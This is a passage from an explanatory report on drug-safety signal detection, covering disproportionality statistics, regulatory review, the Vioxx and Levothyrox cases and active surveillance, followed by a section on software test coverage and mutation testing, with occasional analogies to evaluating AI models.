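Regulators then need a rule for choosing which pairs of drug and event to examine more closely. Evans, Waller and Davis published one of the best-known rules in 2001. According to *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis* (Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet, 2009), the British regulator used it to select pairs with at least three reports, a PRR above 2 and a chi-squared value above 4.

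Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table's four cells are from those expected if the drug and event were unrelated. The analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts in each cell, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the four results. If the drug and event were unrelated, a value above 4 would occur a little less than one time in twenty.

For drug X, chi-squared is about 38, nearly all of it from the cell with 12 reports. A common correction for small counts lowers it to about 34. With 12 reports and a PRR of 5, drug X easily passes the rule. A new drug with two reports of hearing loss among its first 20 would have a PRR of about 17 but fail, because the rule requires at least three reports.

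A computer can build the same table for every combination of drug and event that has ever appeared in a report, so nobody had to suspect beforehand that drug X harmed hearing. VigiBase contains about 7.5 million such combinations, excluding COVID-19 vaccines. A trait panel has no equivalent of this screening.

The drawback is that this produces too many results. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a different rule that required at least five reports and a PRR whose 95% margin of error was entirely above 1. (For drug X, that margin runs from about 2.8 to 8.7.) In VigiBase, 1.2 million combinations passed, or 16% of the total, and in FAERS, 1.6 million passed, or 21%. No regulator could investigate them all, and many are side effects doctors have known about for decades.

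### Why small counts need shrinking

Among millions of drug-event combinations, some will look extreme by chance. If a rarely used drug and a rare event have an expected count of 0.01 reports, a single report is 100 times the expected number, even though it could easily be a coincidence. If analysts sorted the database by this ratio alone, such coincidences would fill the top of the list.

William DuMouchel, a statistician, published an influential remedy in 1999, the gamma-Poisson shrinker. It is a Bayesian method, which means that it begins with a reasonable guess and adjusts the guess as evidence comes in. DuMouchel assumed that every combination has a true ratio, and that the actual number of reports scatters around that ratio times the expected count, as the numbers of chance events do. (This scatter is the "Poisson" part.)

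The starting guess comes from the database itself. Most drugs don't cause most events, so most true ratios should be fairly close to 1, with a minority much higher. DuMouchel modelled this spread as a mixture of two flexible curves, called gamma distributions, fitted to all the combinations together. The estimate for each combination is a compromise between its own reports and the pattern in the whole database. The overall pattern pulls an estimate based on one report strongly towards the middle, but has much less effect on one based on a hundred.

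The halves in the IC formula are a simple version of the same idea, with a fixed starting guess instead of a fitted one. They have this effect:

| Reports | Expected count | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 12 (drug X) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 |

Shrinkage lowers the lone report's score from 100 to 2.9, below drug X's, while the score for the hundred reports stays far above all the others. Three reports where 0.1 were expected still stand out, so shrinkage doesn't hide every small cluster.

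It does make analysts slower to notice a real effect that has just begun to appear, which is one reason regulators don't rely on statistics alone. The European Medicines Agency's definition of a signal allows for one based on a single observed reaction, and one well-described case can be worth following up if the event almost never happens without a drug. Of the potential signals the agency reviewed in 2025, 68% came from screening its own database, EudraVigilance, and another 27% came from the scientific literature.

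### What a signal doesn't show

A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a drug and an event. The evidence is strong enough to investigate, but it is not proof and is easily overinterpreted.

A signal doesn't show how common the harm is. Hearing loss appears in 3% of the reports about drug X, but that doesn't mean 3% of the people who take it lose their hearing. If two million people took the drug, 12 reports would be one for every 167,000 of them. The real rate would almost certainly be higher, because most people who suffer a side effect never report it, but the database can't show how much higher. FDAnews' *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse Drug Reactions* pointed out that when WHO opened VigiBase's summary figures to the public, it didn't include how many patients were exposed to each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

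Among the VigiBase reports that give a medical outcome, 10.5% mention a death. This share greatly overstates how often side effects are fatal, because people are far more likely to report a death than a rash.

A signal also does not show that the drug caused the event. Estacio-Moreno and colleagues give an example from French reports. An earlier analysis of such reports had linked opium to diarrhoea, although opium causes constipation. The link appeared because the patients had taken a pill that combines colchicine, which does cause diarrhoea, with a little opium to reduce it.

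The same analysis also linked sucralfate, a stomach medicine, to a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. All of those patients were also taking heparin, a blood thinner known to cause this shortage. The high PRR for sucralfate was calculated correctly, and it would have stayed high no matter how many more such reports came in.

Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to post a quarterly list of potential serious risks it has found in its database. The agency stresses that being on the list doesn't mean a drug has the risk, and that patients shouldn't take the list as advice to stop their medicine.

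### From a signal to a new label

People therefore have to read the cases. Reviewers usually begin by checking whether the effect is already known. Estacio-Moreno and colleagues examined 95 of the pairs that their method picked out of the French reports, and 61 were known side effects.

For the rest, reviewers ask whether the event began after the patient started the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and whether something else could explain it. Florence's cases meet the second criterion, since the patients' symptoms eased when they stopped taking thalidomide.

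Many reviewers use the Naranjo scale, which has ten such questions. They classify the drug as a definite cause if the answers total 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause at 0 or less. Answering the questions takes time, and the FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011.

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) used language models to help assess whether drugs caused reported events, in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. Four AI agents gathered evidence and wrote out their reasoning on 1,562 drug-event combinations from 215 American reports. A junior assessor turned this into scores, and the resulting verdicts matched the experts' in 79% of cases. The experts' scores had also started with a junior assessor, before a senior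 colleague reviewed them, so the two sets may agree more than fully independent ones would. For now, the system assists human reviewers rather than replacing them.

In the EU, a signal goes through several stages, which the European Medicines Agency calls detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and recommendation. The agency monitors the drugs that have EU-wide approval, and national regulators share out the others. In 2025 computers produced 14,555 statistical summaries for the reviewers, covering 2,799 active substances. From these and other sources, the agency's own staff picked out 1,201 potential signals for detailed review. By the end of the year they stood as follows:

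| Result | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without further action | 894 | 74% |
| Still under review | 175 | 15% |
| Kept under watch | 99 | 8% |
| Passed to the drug safety committee | 33 | 3% |

The committee, called the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, also received 27 signals from national regulators, which made 60 in all. It recommended changing the product information in response to 26 of them and thought ordinary monitoring was enough for 12. Another 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about older people hospitalized after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral, which is a formal EU review of a medicine.

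One of the 26 was the tattoo reaction. The committee looked at six related cancer drugs and weighed the reports in EudraVigilance, the published cases and a review by the companies selling them. On 4 September 2025 it decided the evidence was strong enough for dabrafenib and trametinib taken together. It gave the manufacturer, Novartis, two months from publication to apply for the change, according to the European Medicines Agency's *PRAC recommendations on signals* (2025). The companies selling the other four drugs only had to keep watching for cases.

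The new line in the patient leaflet, "Skin reactions localised in tattoos", appears under side effects whose frequency "cannot be estimated from the available data". Regulators had enough evidence to warn people about this side effect, although they could not say how likely it was.

Most signals that lead to action result in a change of wording like this, but regulators can go further. The committee recommended a direct letter to doctors as well as new product information for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Doctors already knew of that risk, but the signal concerned a new aspect of it.

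The FDA has similar options. It can decide that the drug isn't responsible, ask for more data, change the label, or require a programme to manage the risk. If none of that is enough, the drug can come off the market, temporarily or permanently.

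## How well does drug safety monitoring work?

Researchers test screening rules such as the PRR on drugs whose side effects doctors already know. The most widely used reference set, from an American research project called the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, has 399 pairs of a drug and an event. The drug causes the event in 165 pairs and almost certainly doesn't in the other 234. The pairs cover only four events: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper gut.

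### Scoring the rules

In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used the answer key to test detection rules on 21 million VigiBase reports. A standard rule based on the reporting odds ratio missed 36% of the real side effects and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless pairs. A rule based on the information component performed almost identically. Harpaz and others had tested the same pairs on American reports in 2013 and got somewhat worse results. Khouri and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the smaller American database.

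About 86% of the pairs that the standard rule flagged were real side effects. But 41% of the pairs in the answer key are real, and the share in a whole database is surely far lower, so a smaller share of the rule's flags would be right there. If 1% of 10,000 pairs were real, the rule would flag about 64 of the 100 real side effects and about 720 of the 9,900 harmless pairs, and only 8% of its flags would be right.

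The results also depend heavily on which reports the analyst uses. These are four of the seven versions that the researchers tried, all with the reporting odds ratio:

| Reports in the analysis | Real side effects missed | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that name the drug as a suspect | 36% | 7% |
| Same, but compared only with similar drugs | 52% | 17% |
| Only reports from the drug's first five years on sale | 60% | 3% |
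| Also reports where the patient took the drug but nobody suspected it | 24% | 38% |

For almost 60% of the pairs, at least one version raised a flag and at least one didn't. All seven versions gave the same result for only 37 of the 165 real side effects. An analyst who wants a drug to look dangerous, or safe, can often find a respectable method that gives that result.

The choice of formula matters much less. PROTECT, a European research project, compared 15 screening rules in seven report databases and found that none was best overall. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the project advised picking whichever statistic is easiest to use and understand, and setting the threshold by weighing early warning against the number of false alarms that staff can handle. Analysing age groups and countries separately also helped. The drug company Biogen likewise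 found that no method beat all the others in its internal data, and that performance depended on the threshold, according to *Statistical Signal Detection Algorithm in Safety Data*.

### How much time does screening gain?

Regulators care more about finding new side effects sooner than about rediscovering old ones. In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the European Medicines Agency used its own past records to test whether a PRR rule could do this. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 side effects to the official information on 191 products, and the agency classed 405 of them as medically important. It then checked when the rule would have flagged each one.

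The rule would have flagged 217 of the 405 side effects (54%) earlier than the existing methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study, which together make up nearly half of the total. It would also have given staff 1,561 flags to assess, or about seven for every side effect it caught early. That workload seems reasonable for catching a serious side effect early, but the agency concluded that statistics should supplement, not replace, older methods such as reading individual cases and the medical literature.

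Combining side-effect reports with other kinds of data can improve detection. In *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues combined American reports with insurance claims and the searches of 80 million internet users. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a real side effect above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Reports alone scored 0.78, and the combination scored 0.87.

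The researchers also tested 62 side effects that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013. For this test, they used medical papers instead of internet searches. When they allowed 5% of harmless pairs to raise a false alarm, they could detect the side effects in the combined data an average of three and a half years before the label changed. About 10% of the side effects went undetected no matter how many false alarms they allowed.

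These lead times probably make monitoring look better than it is. A label changes long after someone first worries about a drug. Harpaz and colleagues point out that regulators often change the label because of the reports, so the reports will look good at predicting the change.

All these studies test methods only against side effects that somebody eventually found. If a drug causes harm that no doctor, trial or database has ever linked to it, that harm isn't on the list of 165 or the list of 405, and missing it doesn't count against any method. The miss rates above are therefore closer to a minimum.

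### Four ways that reports mislead

The standard estimate of how many side effects go unreported comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study found side effects by other means, such as going through hospital records, and checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

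Even severe drug reactions go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes in six years, 4% of which had been reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian hospital had filed reports for 72% of the patients with severe skin reactions.

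The share of cases that go unreported varies too much to find the true number by simply multiplying the reports. At the median rate of underreporting, the 12 reports of hearing loss for the invented drug X would represent 200 real cases. But the middle half of the estimates in Hazell and Shakir's review ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, which would mean between 67 and 600 cases.

Under-reporting makes a drug look safer in raw counts than it is, and it delays signals because cases take longer to accumulate. It distorts a ratio like the PRR less, because if doctors reported 6% of everything, each event's share of a drug's reports would stay the same. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors report some events, or some drugs, more readily than others.

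Publicity can raise a drug's PRR even when the drug hasn't changed. After a television item about hearing loss and drug X, patients who had never thought to blame the drug send in reports, and so do some whose hearing loss has another cause. If 36 extra reports arrive, the PRR jumps from 5 to 18. This exaggerates the publicised side effect and makes the drug's other side effects look slightly smaller, because each now makes up a smaller share of the drug's reports.

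New drugs may attract extra attention for a similar reason. In the 1980s, J. C. P. Weber noticed that side-effect reports for several anti-inflammatory drugs rose for about two years after launch and then fell, although people kept taking the drugs. Comparing a new drug's yearly count with an older rival's could therefore make the new drug look worse when it isn't. But most of the 62 drugs that Hoffman and colleagues studied, all approved by the FDA between 2006 and 2010, didn't follow this pattern.

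Masking does the opposite and hides real effects. A drug with many reports of one side effect can raise that side effect's rate in the comparison group that the PRR relies on. If the example also included a drug Y with 10,000 reports, half of them about hearing loss, then hearing loss would make up 5.1% of the reports on drugs other than X, instead of 0.6%. It would still make up 3% of the reports on X, so the PRR for X would fall from 5 to about 0.6, and a real signal would disappear. An analyst can remove Y and recalculate, but only after noticing that Y is the problem.

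People still publish these analyses despite their weaknesses, because the databases are open, the calculation takes minutes, and a striking ratio is enough for a paper. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticizes the "spin" in several such papers, which treat a signal as proof of cause or use it to calculate how common a side effect is. These papers may frighten patients needlessly.

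In 2024 a group of 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators responded with a guideline, READUS-PV. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, it has 14 items that authors should report, and four more for the abstract. It doesn't tell them how to do the analysis. A checklist can help readers spot a convenient choice of method, but it can't reveal analyses that an author ran and left out. Khouri and colleagues had suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, which would address those omissions more directly. A later commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, calls the guideline's practical value "speculative" until someone tests whether it reduces false positives.

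### Rofecoxib: a common event that got more common

Rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, relieved arthritis pain and was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but it also caused heart attacks. Spontaneous reports are a poor way to catch that kind of harm. When a 68-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor thinks of age, smoking and blood pressure, and has no particular reason to report a painkiller to the FDA.

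Randomised trials showed that Merck's painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack. In 2000 Merck published VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks were at least four times as common on rofecoxib. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had harmed the heart or naproxen had protected it. Merck argued that naproxen was protective, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years.

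The APPROVe trial, which settled the dispute over rofecoxib, was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. About 2,600 people took either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

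Case reports were of little use because a patient's file doesn't show whether the drug caused the illness. Of the 46 people in the trial who fell ill on rofecoxib, about 26 would probably have fallen ill without it. A careful reviewer could read all 46 files and learn almost nothing, because the harm could be detected only by comparing the trial's two groups.

Rofecoxib also shows that an open-ended search can miss an increase in a familiar event. Every regulator watches for heart attacks, and the reporting system accepts reports of any event, but it was still poor at detecting that heart attacks had become about twice as common.

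### Levothyrox: a new version of an old drug

In 2017 about three million people in France took Levothyrox, a thyroid hormone tablet made by the German company Merck KGaA. People with an underactive thyroid usually take the hormone for life. Small differences in dose matter, so doctors adjust each patient's dose in small steps, using blood tests, until it is right.

The old tablets could lose strength in storage, so the French drug agency asked for a more stable version. The company kept the hormone the same and replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid. Pharmacies began selling the new version in late March 2017, and nearly everyone switched because the old one was no longer available. This change is one of the closest parallels to fine-tuning in drug monitoring.

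The new version of Levothyrox had passed the usual test for such a change, average bioequivalence. Researchers gave 204 healthy volunteers one large dose of each version, some weeks apart, and measured how much hormone reached the blood over the three days after each dose. They calculated the average ratio of new to old. For most drugs, the whole margin of error around that ratio must lie between 80% and 125%. European regulators narrow the range to about 90% to 111% for drugs like this one, where small differences matter. The new version's average ratio was very close to 100%.

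Patients then began to complain of exhaustion, headaches, dizziness, insomnia, cramps and hair loss. A petition spread over the summer, and the press began covering the story in August. By the end of November the French monitoring centres had received more than 17,000 reports, from under 1% of the people taking the tablets. The government arranged to import the old version that autumn, and hundreds of thousands of patients switched to other brands.

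In 2019 Concordet and colleagues reanalyzed the volunteers' data one person at a time. More than half had an individual ratio outside the range required for the average. Such differences can easily cancel out in an average. If half the volunteers absorbed 20% more hormone from the new tablets and the other half 20% less, the average ratio would be exactly 100%, but every one of them would need a new dose. Concordet and colleagues argued that the test was designed around the wrong question. It showed that the two versions were the same on average, but a patient who has spent months finding the right dose needs to know whether they are the same for him or her.

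The reanalysis shows that the test couldn't rule out problems for individual patients, but it doesn't show that such problems existed. People don't absorb even the same tablet identically each time. If the two versions were exactly alike, and a person's hormone level typically varied by about 20% from one dose to the next, about 70% of the volunteers would still fall outside the range by chance. Each volunteer took each version only once, so the data can't separate this ordinary variation from a real difference between the tablets. A trial in which everybody took each version twice could have separated the two.

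French health officials then used national insurance records to compare about a million people who switched in 2017 with a similar number who had taken the old version a year earlier. People who switched saw doctors somewhat more often, particularly between August and October, but officials found no clear rise in deaths, hospital admissions or sick leave. This is good evidence against widespread serious harm, but the records are much less useful for detecting headaches and exhaustion, which seldom put anyone in hospital. Patients may have made the extra visits because they felt ill or because they were worried.

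Publicity explains some of the reports. The symptoms are common in people who take no drugs, complaints surged after the press coverage, and people who expect a side effect are more likely to feel one (the nocebo effect). Something similar happened in New Zealand ten years earlier, when a manufacturer changed its thyroid tablets. The authorities there received about 1,400 reports in 18 months, compared with 14 in the previous 30 years. Faasse and colleagues found that after television coverage, reports rose mainly for the symptoms the programmes had mentioned.

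Still, publicity can't easily explain all the reports, because some patients complained before August and some had blood tests showing that their hormone level had moved out of range. Most likely, the new tablets changed the effective dose for a minority of patients and the coverage prompted many more reports, though nobody has established the size of either group. Concordet's criticism and the insurance study can both be right, since the criticism is about individual patients and the study is about serious harm across a population.

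Roche, Robert and Salam (2022), in *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks*, asked whether the authorities could have reacted sooner by monitoring Doctissimo, a French health forum. They collected 110,260 comments by 7,650 people who discussed the drug between 2000 and 2020, and trained a model to tell normal periods from abnormal ones by the words people used. The best version was right 75% of the time. But they tested it on one scandal whose dates were already known, and forum users read the same newspapers as the patients who filed reports. Such a system might warn earlier that patients are upset without helping much to find out why.

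### Looking in health records instead

The rofecoxib and Levothyrox cases both required comparing people who took a product with similar people who didn't. Active surveillance makes such comparisons routinely. Investigators search the health records of a known population for signs of harm rather than waiting for reports, so they know how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up in 1990, monitors vaccine safety using records from several large healthcare organisations. The FDA's version, Sentinel, also covers medicines. Congress ordered it in 2007, three years after the withdrawal of Vioxx. In Sentinel, insurers and hospitals keep their own data but store it in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and send back totals rather than patients' files.

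One good way to use such records is to compare patients with themselves. The analyst compares how often people have heart attacks while taking a drug with how often the same people have them while not taking it. Traits that stay constant, such as genes or a lifelong smoking habit, then cancel out. But a drug for chest pain will still appear to cause heart attacks, because people start taking it when their hearts are getting worse.

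Health records have not consistently outperformed side-effect reports. *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data* (2014) tested both on pairs of drugs and health events already known to be linked or unlinked. American reports identified 77% of the real side effects and correctly cleared 98% of the unlinked pairs. European health records identified between 45% and 73% of the real side effects, depending on the method, and cleared between 82% and 96% of the unlinked pairs. These figures use data from all years, including reports sent after a warning had made a side effect widely known. When the researchers used only data from before regulators acted, the results changed in ways that depended on the type of side effect.

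The performance of detection methods also varies more with health records than with reports. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* reviews studies that used health records. In three of them, comparing patients with themselves scored 0.68, 0.75 and 0.81, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. Comparing sick people with healthy ones, a traditional design, scored between 0.54 and 0.62 in the same three studies. A machine learning method had the highest average score in the review, 0.86.

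Records contain only what a doctor wrote down or billed for. Insurance claims would probably never show that a drug makes eyelashes grow, and they would capture most of the Levothyrox symptoms poorly. Regulators need both reports and records, because reports are better for detecting effects that a patient or doctor can recognise as strange, while records are better for detecting increases in common illnesses.

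### Checking every week without crying wolf

Active surveillance should be quick, so the people running it want to look at the data every week, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a single test of a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing the growing data ten times by the same standard has about a 19% chance of producing at least one. With 50 tests, the chance is about 32%.

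Sequential tests solve this by raising the bar at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. A common one, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, compares the number of cases so far with the number expected if the product were harmless. When there are more cases than expected, the score is

score = observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − (observed − expected)

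Suppose the analysts plan to watch a vaccine until ten seizures would be expected by chance. The score then has to reach about 3.47 to raise an alarm. Halfway through the winter, four seizures would be expected by chance. If the analysts have seen ten, the score is 10 × ln(2.5) − 6 ≈ 3.2, which isn't enough. With 11, it is about 4.1, which raises the alarm. Because they check every week, they need two more cases than the nine that would have been enough if they had planned to look only once, at that moment.

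The Vaccine Safety Datalink showed in 2008 that safety monitoring can work. Its weekly checks found that toddlers were having more seizures 7 to 10 days after a new combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox than after the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A larger analysis estimated about one extra feverish seizure for every 2,300 children given the combined vaccine instead of the older vaccine and a separate chickenpox injection, an increase that few doctors would have seen enough children to notice.

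However, these tests track only a handful of outcomes that experts choose beforehand, and seizures were among them. The tests are poor general-purpose screening tools. Slides from OHDSI (2018), an international network for research on health records, list a score of only 0.23 for this test in one comparison, which is worse than guessing. The low score probably reflects a use that the test was not designed for.

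### Searching thousands of outcomes at once

With tree-based scanning, researchers don't have to choose which outcome to test. Hospitals and insurers already record illnesses with standard codes, which are arranged in a tree. For example, "seizure with fever" falls under seizures, which fall under diseases of the nervous system. The method tests every category, broad or narrow, which can mean thousands of overlapping outcomes.

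Testing the branches matters because doctors code the same problem in different ways. Suppose a drug causes seizures, and doctors record the cases under three codes. We would expect four cases under each code by chance, but there are eight, seven and eight. The formula above gives these codes scores of about 1.5, 0.9 and 1.5, none of which looks remarkable. The branch that contains all three codes has 23 cases where 12 were expected, so it scores about 4.0.

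With thousands of tests, something will always score well by chance. The computer therefore simulates thousands of datasets in which the drug has no effect, scans the whole tree in each, and records the highest score. A branch in the real data counts as a signal only if it beats the highest score in at least 95% of the simulated datasets. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the entire tree to 5%, but a weak effect needs a higher score to count as a signal than it would if someone had chosen to test for it in advance.

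Analysts can run the same scan on spontaneous reports. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* did so and found as many signals as the simple ratios did or fewer, with a reasonable balance between misses and false alarms. It found a possible link between the vaccine and cellulitis, a skin infection. There is little evidence on how accurate the scan is, though, because that comparison had no agreed standard for which signals were real, and the OHDSI slides leave the space for tree-based scanning blank.

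If a scan of Sentinel turns up a surprising link, the safest way to check it is to study different patients. Sentinel is the obvious place to do a follow-up study, but a fluke in the data will still be there when somebody looks again. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2018) put this problem on the agenda of a workshop on signal detection in Sentinel, along with how to tell the public about results that may turn out to be false alarms.

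The tree is still a list, though a very long one. It can reveal that a drug causes an illness no one expected, but only if the illness has a code and the patient sees a doctor.

### Approving a drug without knowing everything

Regulators approve drugs that may have unknown side effects, because they could never be sure that a drug has none. In the EU, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists the important confirmed and suspected risks and, under a separate heading, "missing information". For each entry, the company says how it will learn more and how it will protect patients in the meantime. The idea is about twenty years old, and the European Medicines Agency's 2006 draft guideline on statistical screening had a chapter on targeted monitoring and risk management plans.

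For example, when Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine went on sale, its risk management plan listed missing information on use in pregnancy and breastfeeding, use in frail patients and people with weakened immune systems, interactions with other vaccines, and long-term safety. The regulator approved the vaccine despite these publicly disclosed gaps because the benefit was large and the disease was killing people.

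Regulators can also make approval conditional on further work, such as a safety study after launch with a set deadline. Once the study fills a gap listed in the plan, that entry is removed. If the company doesn't deliver, the regulator can restrict the drug or suspend its licence, although it is hard to take a useful medicine away from patients.

"Missing information" covers only the gaps that somebody can name, such as a lack of studies in pregnant women. It doesn't cover effects that nobody has thought to look for, such as a drug making tattoos swell. For those, the EU relies on a cruder measure. New medicines carry an upside-down black triangle in their leaflets, usually for five years, to show that regulators are watching them especially closely. The text beside it asks patients and doctors to report any side effect. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform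 Decision‐Making* says that signal detection in general must be able to catch unexpected effects "of almost any kind".

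## What does test coverage measure, and what does it miss?

Software engineers can do more of their testing for problems before release than drug regulators can, because rerunning a program takes almost no effort. After each change, engineers rerun their old tests, which they call a regression suite.

A test gives a program an input and checks the output. For a program that adds numbers, one test might enter 2 and 3 and check that the result is 5. Large programs can have thousands of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, counted 7,947 in Closure Compiler, a tool that speeds up JavaScript programs.

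A trait panel is much like a regression suite. When either finds nothing, the model or program may be fine, or the tests may be too weak. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) point out in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that a suite is hardest to judge when it has stopped finding bugs. Engineers usually respond by measuring coverage, the share of the program that the tests exercise, which they can do even when every test passes.

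### Three ways to count coverage

This short function, written in the language Python, averages a student's scores. If the user asks, it drops the lowest score first.

```python
def average(scores, drop_lowest):
    total = sum(scores)
    count = len(scores)
    if drop_lowest:
        total = total - min(scores)
        count = count - 1
    return total / count
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Here a single test reaches 100%. It gives the function the scores 4 and 8, has it drop the lowest, and checks that the result is 8.

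Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. The `if` line has two possible outcomes and that test produced only one, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test that uses the same scores but keeps the lowest, with an expected result of 6, brings it to 100%.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, matters when one decision depends on several conditions. Suppose hospital software raises an alert if a patient is over 75 and either weighs under 50 kg or has kidney disease. Two tests could cover both branches without ever including a patient with kidney disease. MC/DC requires tests which show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same. Four are enough here:

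| Over 75 | Under 50 kg | Kidney disease | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first and second rows differ only in age, the first and third only in weight, and the last two only in kidney disease. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires full MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft.

The two tests of the averaging function reach 100% on all three measures. They even follow every possible path through the code. But if a student has only one score and the user asks to drop the lowest, the function divides by zero and crashes.

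Coverage shows whether a line ran, but not whether it ran with the input that makes it fail. The mistake here is also a missing check for a single score, which line coverage can't reveal because it includes only lines that are in the program.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random subsets of the tests that developers had written for five large Java systems. They made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 suites. They then planted thousands of small faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught.

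Suites with higher coverage caught far more faults. The researchers measured this correlation with Kendall's tau, which would be 1 if the suite with higher coverage always caught more faults and 0 if coverage were no guide to which suite caught more. Tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five systems. However, bigger suites usually have higher coverage and catch more faults simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size.

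Stricter measures didn't help, because statement coverage, branch coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites almost identically. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is good. They also questioned whether the aviation rule is worth its cost.

*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, seemed to find the opposite. It compared about 230 open-source Java projects, using the tests their own developers had written. Statement coverage explained 94% of the variation in the share of planted faults that the tests caught. For computer-generated tests, it explained 72%. The 94% is probably too high, because the researchers forced their fitted line through zero, which tends to raise this statistic. But Kendall's tau, which doesn't depend on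 the fitted line, was also high, at 0.82.

The two studies addressed different questions. If one project's tests cover 80% of its code and another's cover 20%, the first project's tests will very likely catch a larger share of the faults. But when two suites for the same program contain 100 tests each, slightly higher coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite will catch more faults.

Both studies also relied on planted faults, which may favour coverage because they are spread more evenly than real bugs. Groce and colleagues note that the tools usually plant at least one fault per statement, and a test can't catch a fault in a statement it never runs.

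Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied 67 real bugs from one Java system and 92 from another. Statement coverage correlated with catching the bug at 0.57 in the first system and 0.77 in the second, while the number of tests correlated at 0.70 and 0.37. The number of tests was the better predictor in the first system and coverage was better in the second, though the researchers didn't separate the two effects.

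Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that comparing random test suites of equal size is misleading. One of their examples is a real bug that 23 of 6,068 available tests can catch. A suite made of a random 10% of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. Since most suites of that size catch the bug, there is little difference between them for coverage or anything else to explain. Even a perfect measure of quality could only reach a correlation of about 0.56 in this case.

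Developers don't choose tests at random. So for each of 231 real bugs, the researchers built suites one test at a time, keeping a test only if it ran code that the earlier ones hadn't. On average, these suites caught the bug more often than random suites of the same size.

This evidence suggests that coverage can help developers choose the next test but is a poor way to decide whether they have enough. A developer who sees 30% coverage knows that most of the program has never run under test, and can look up which parts. At 100%, there is no code left that the tests haven't run, but the program can still have bugs like the one that crashes the averaging function.

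### Planting faults on purpose

The planted faults in these studies come from mutation testing, which is also a way to grade a test suite. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails.

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

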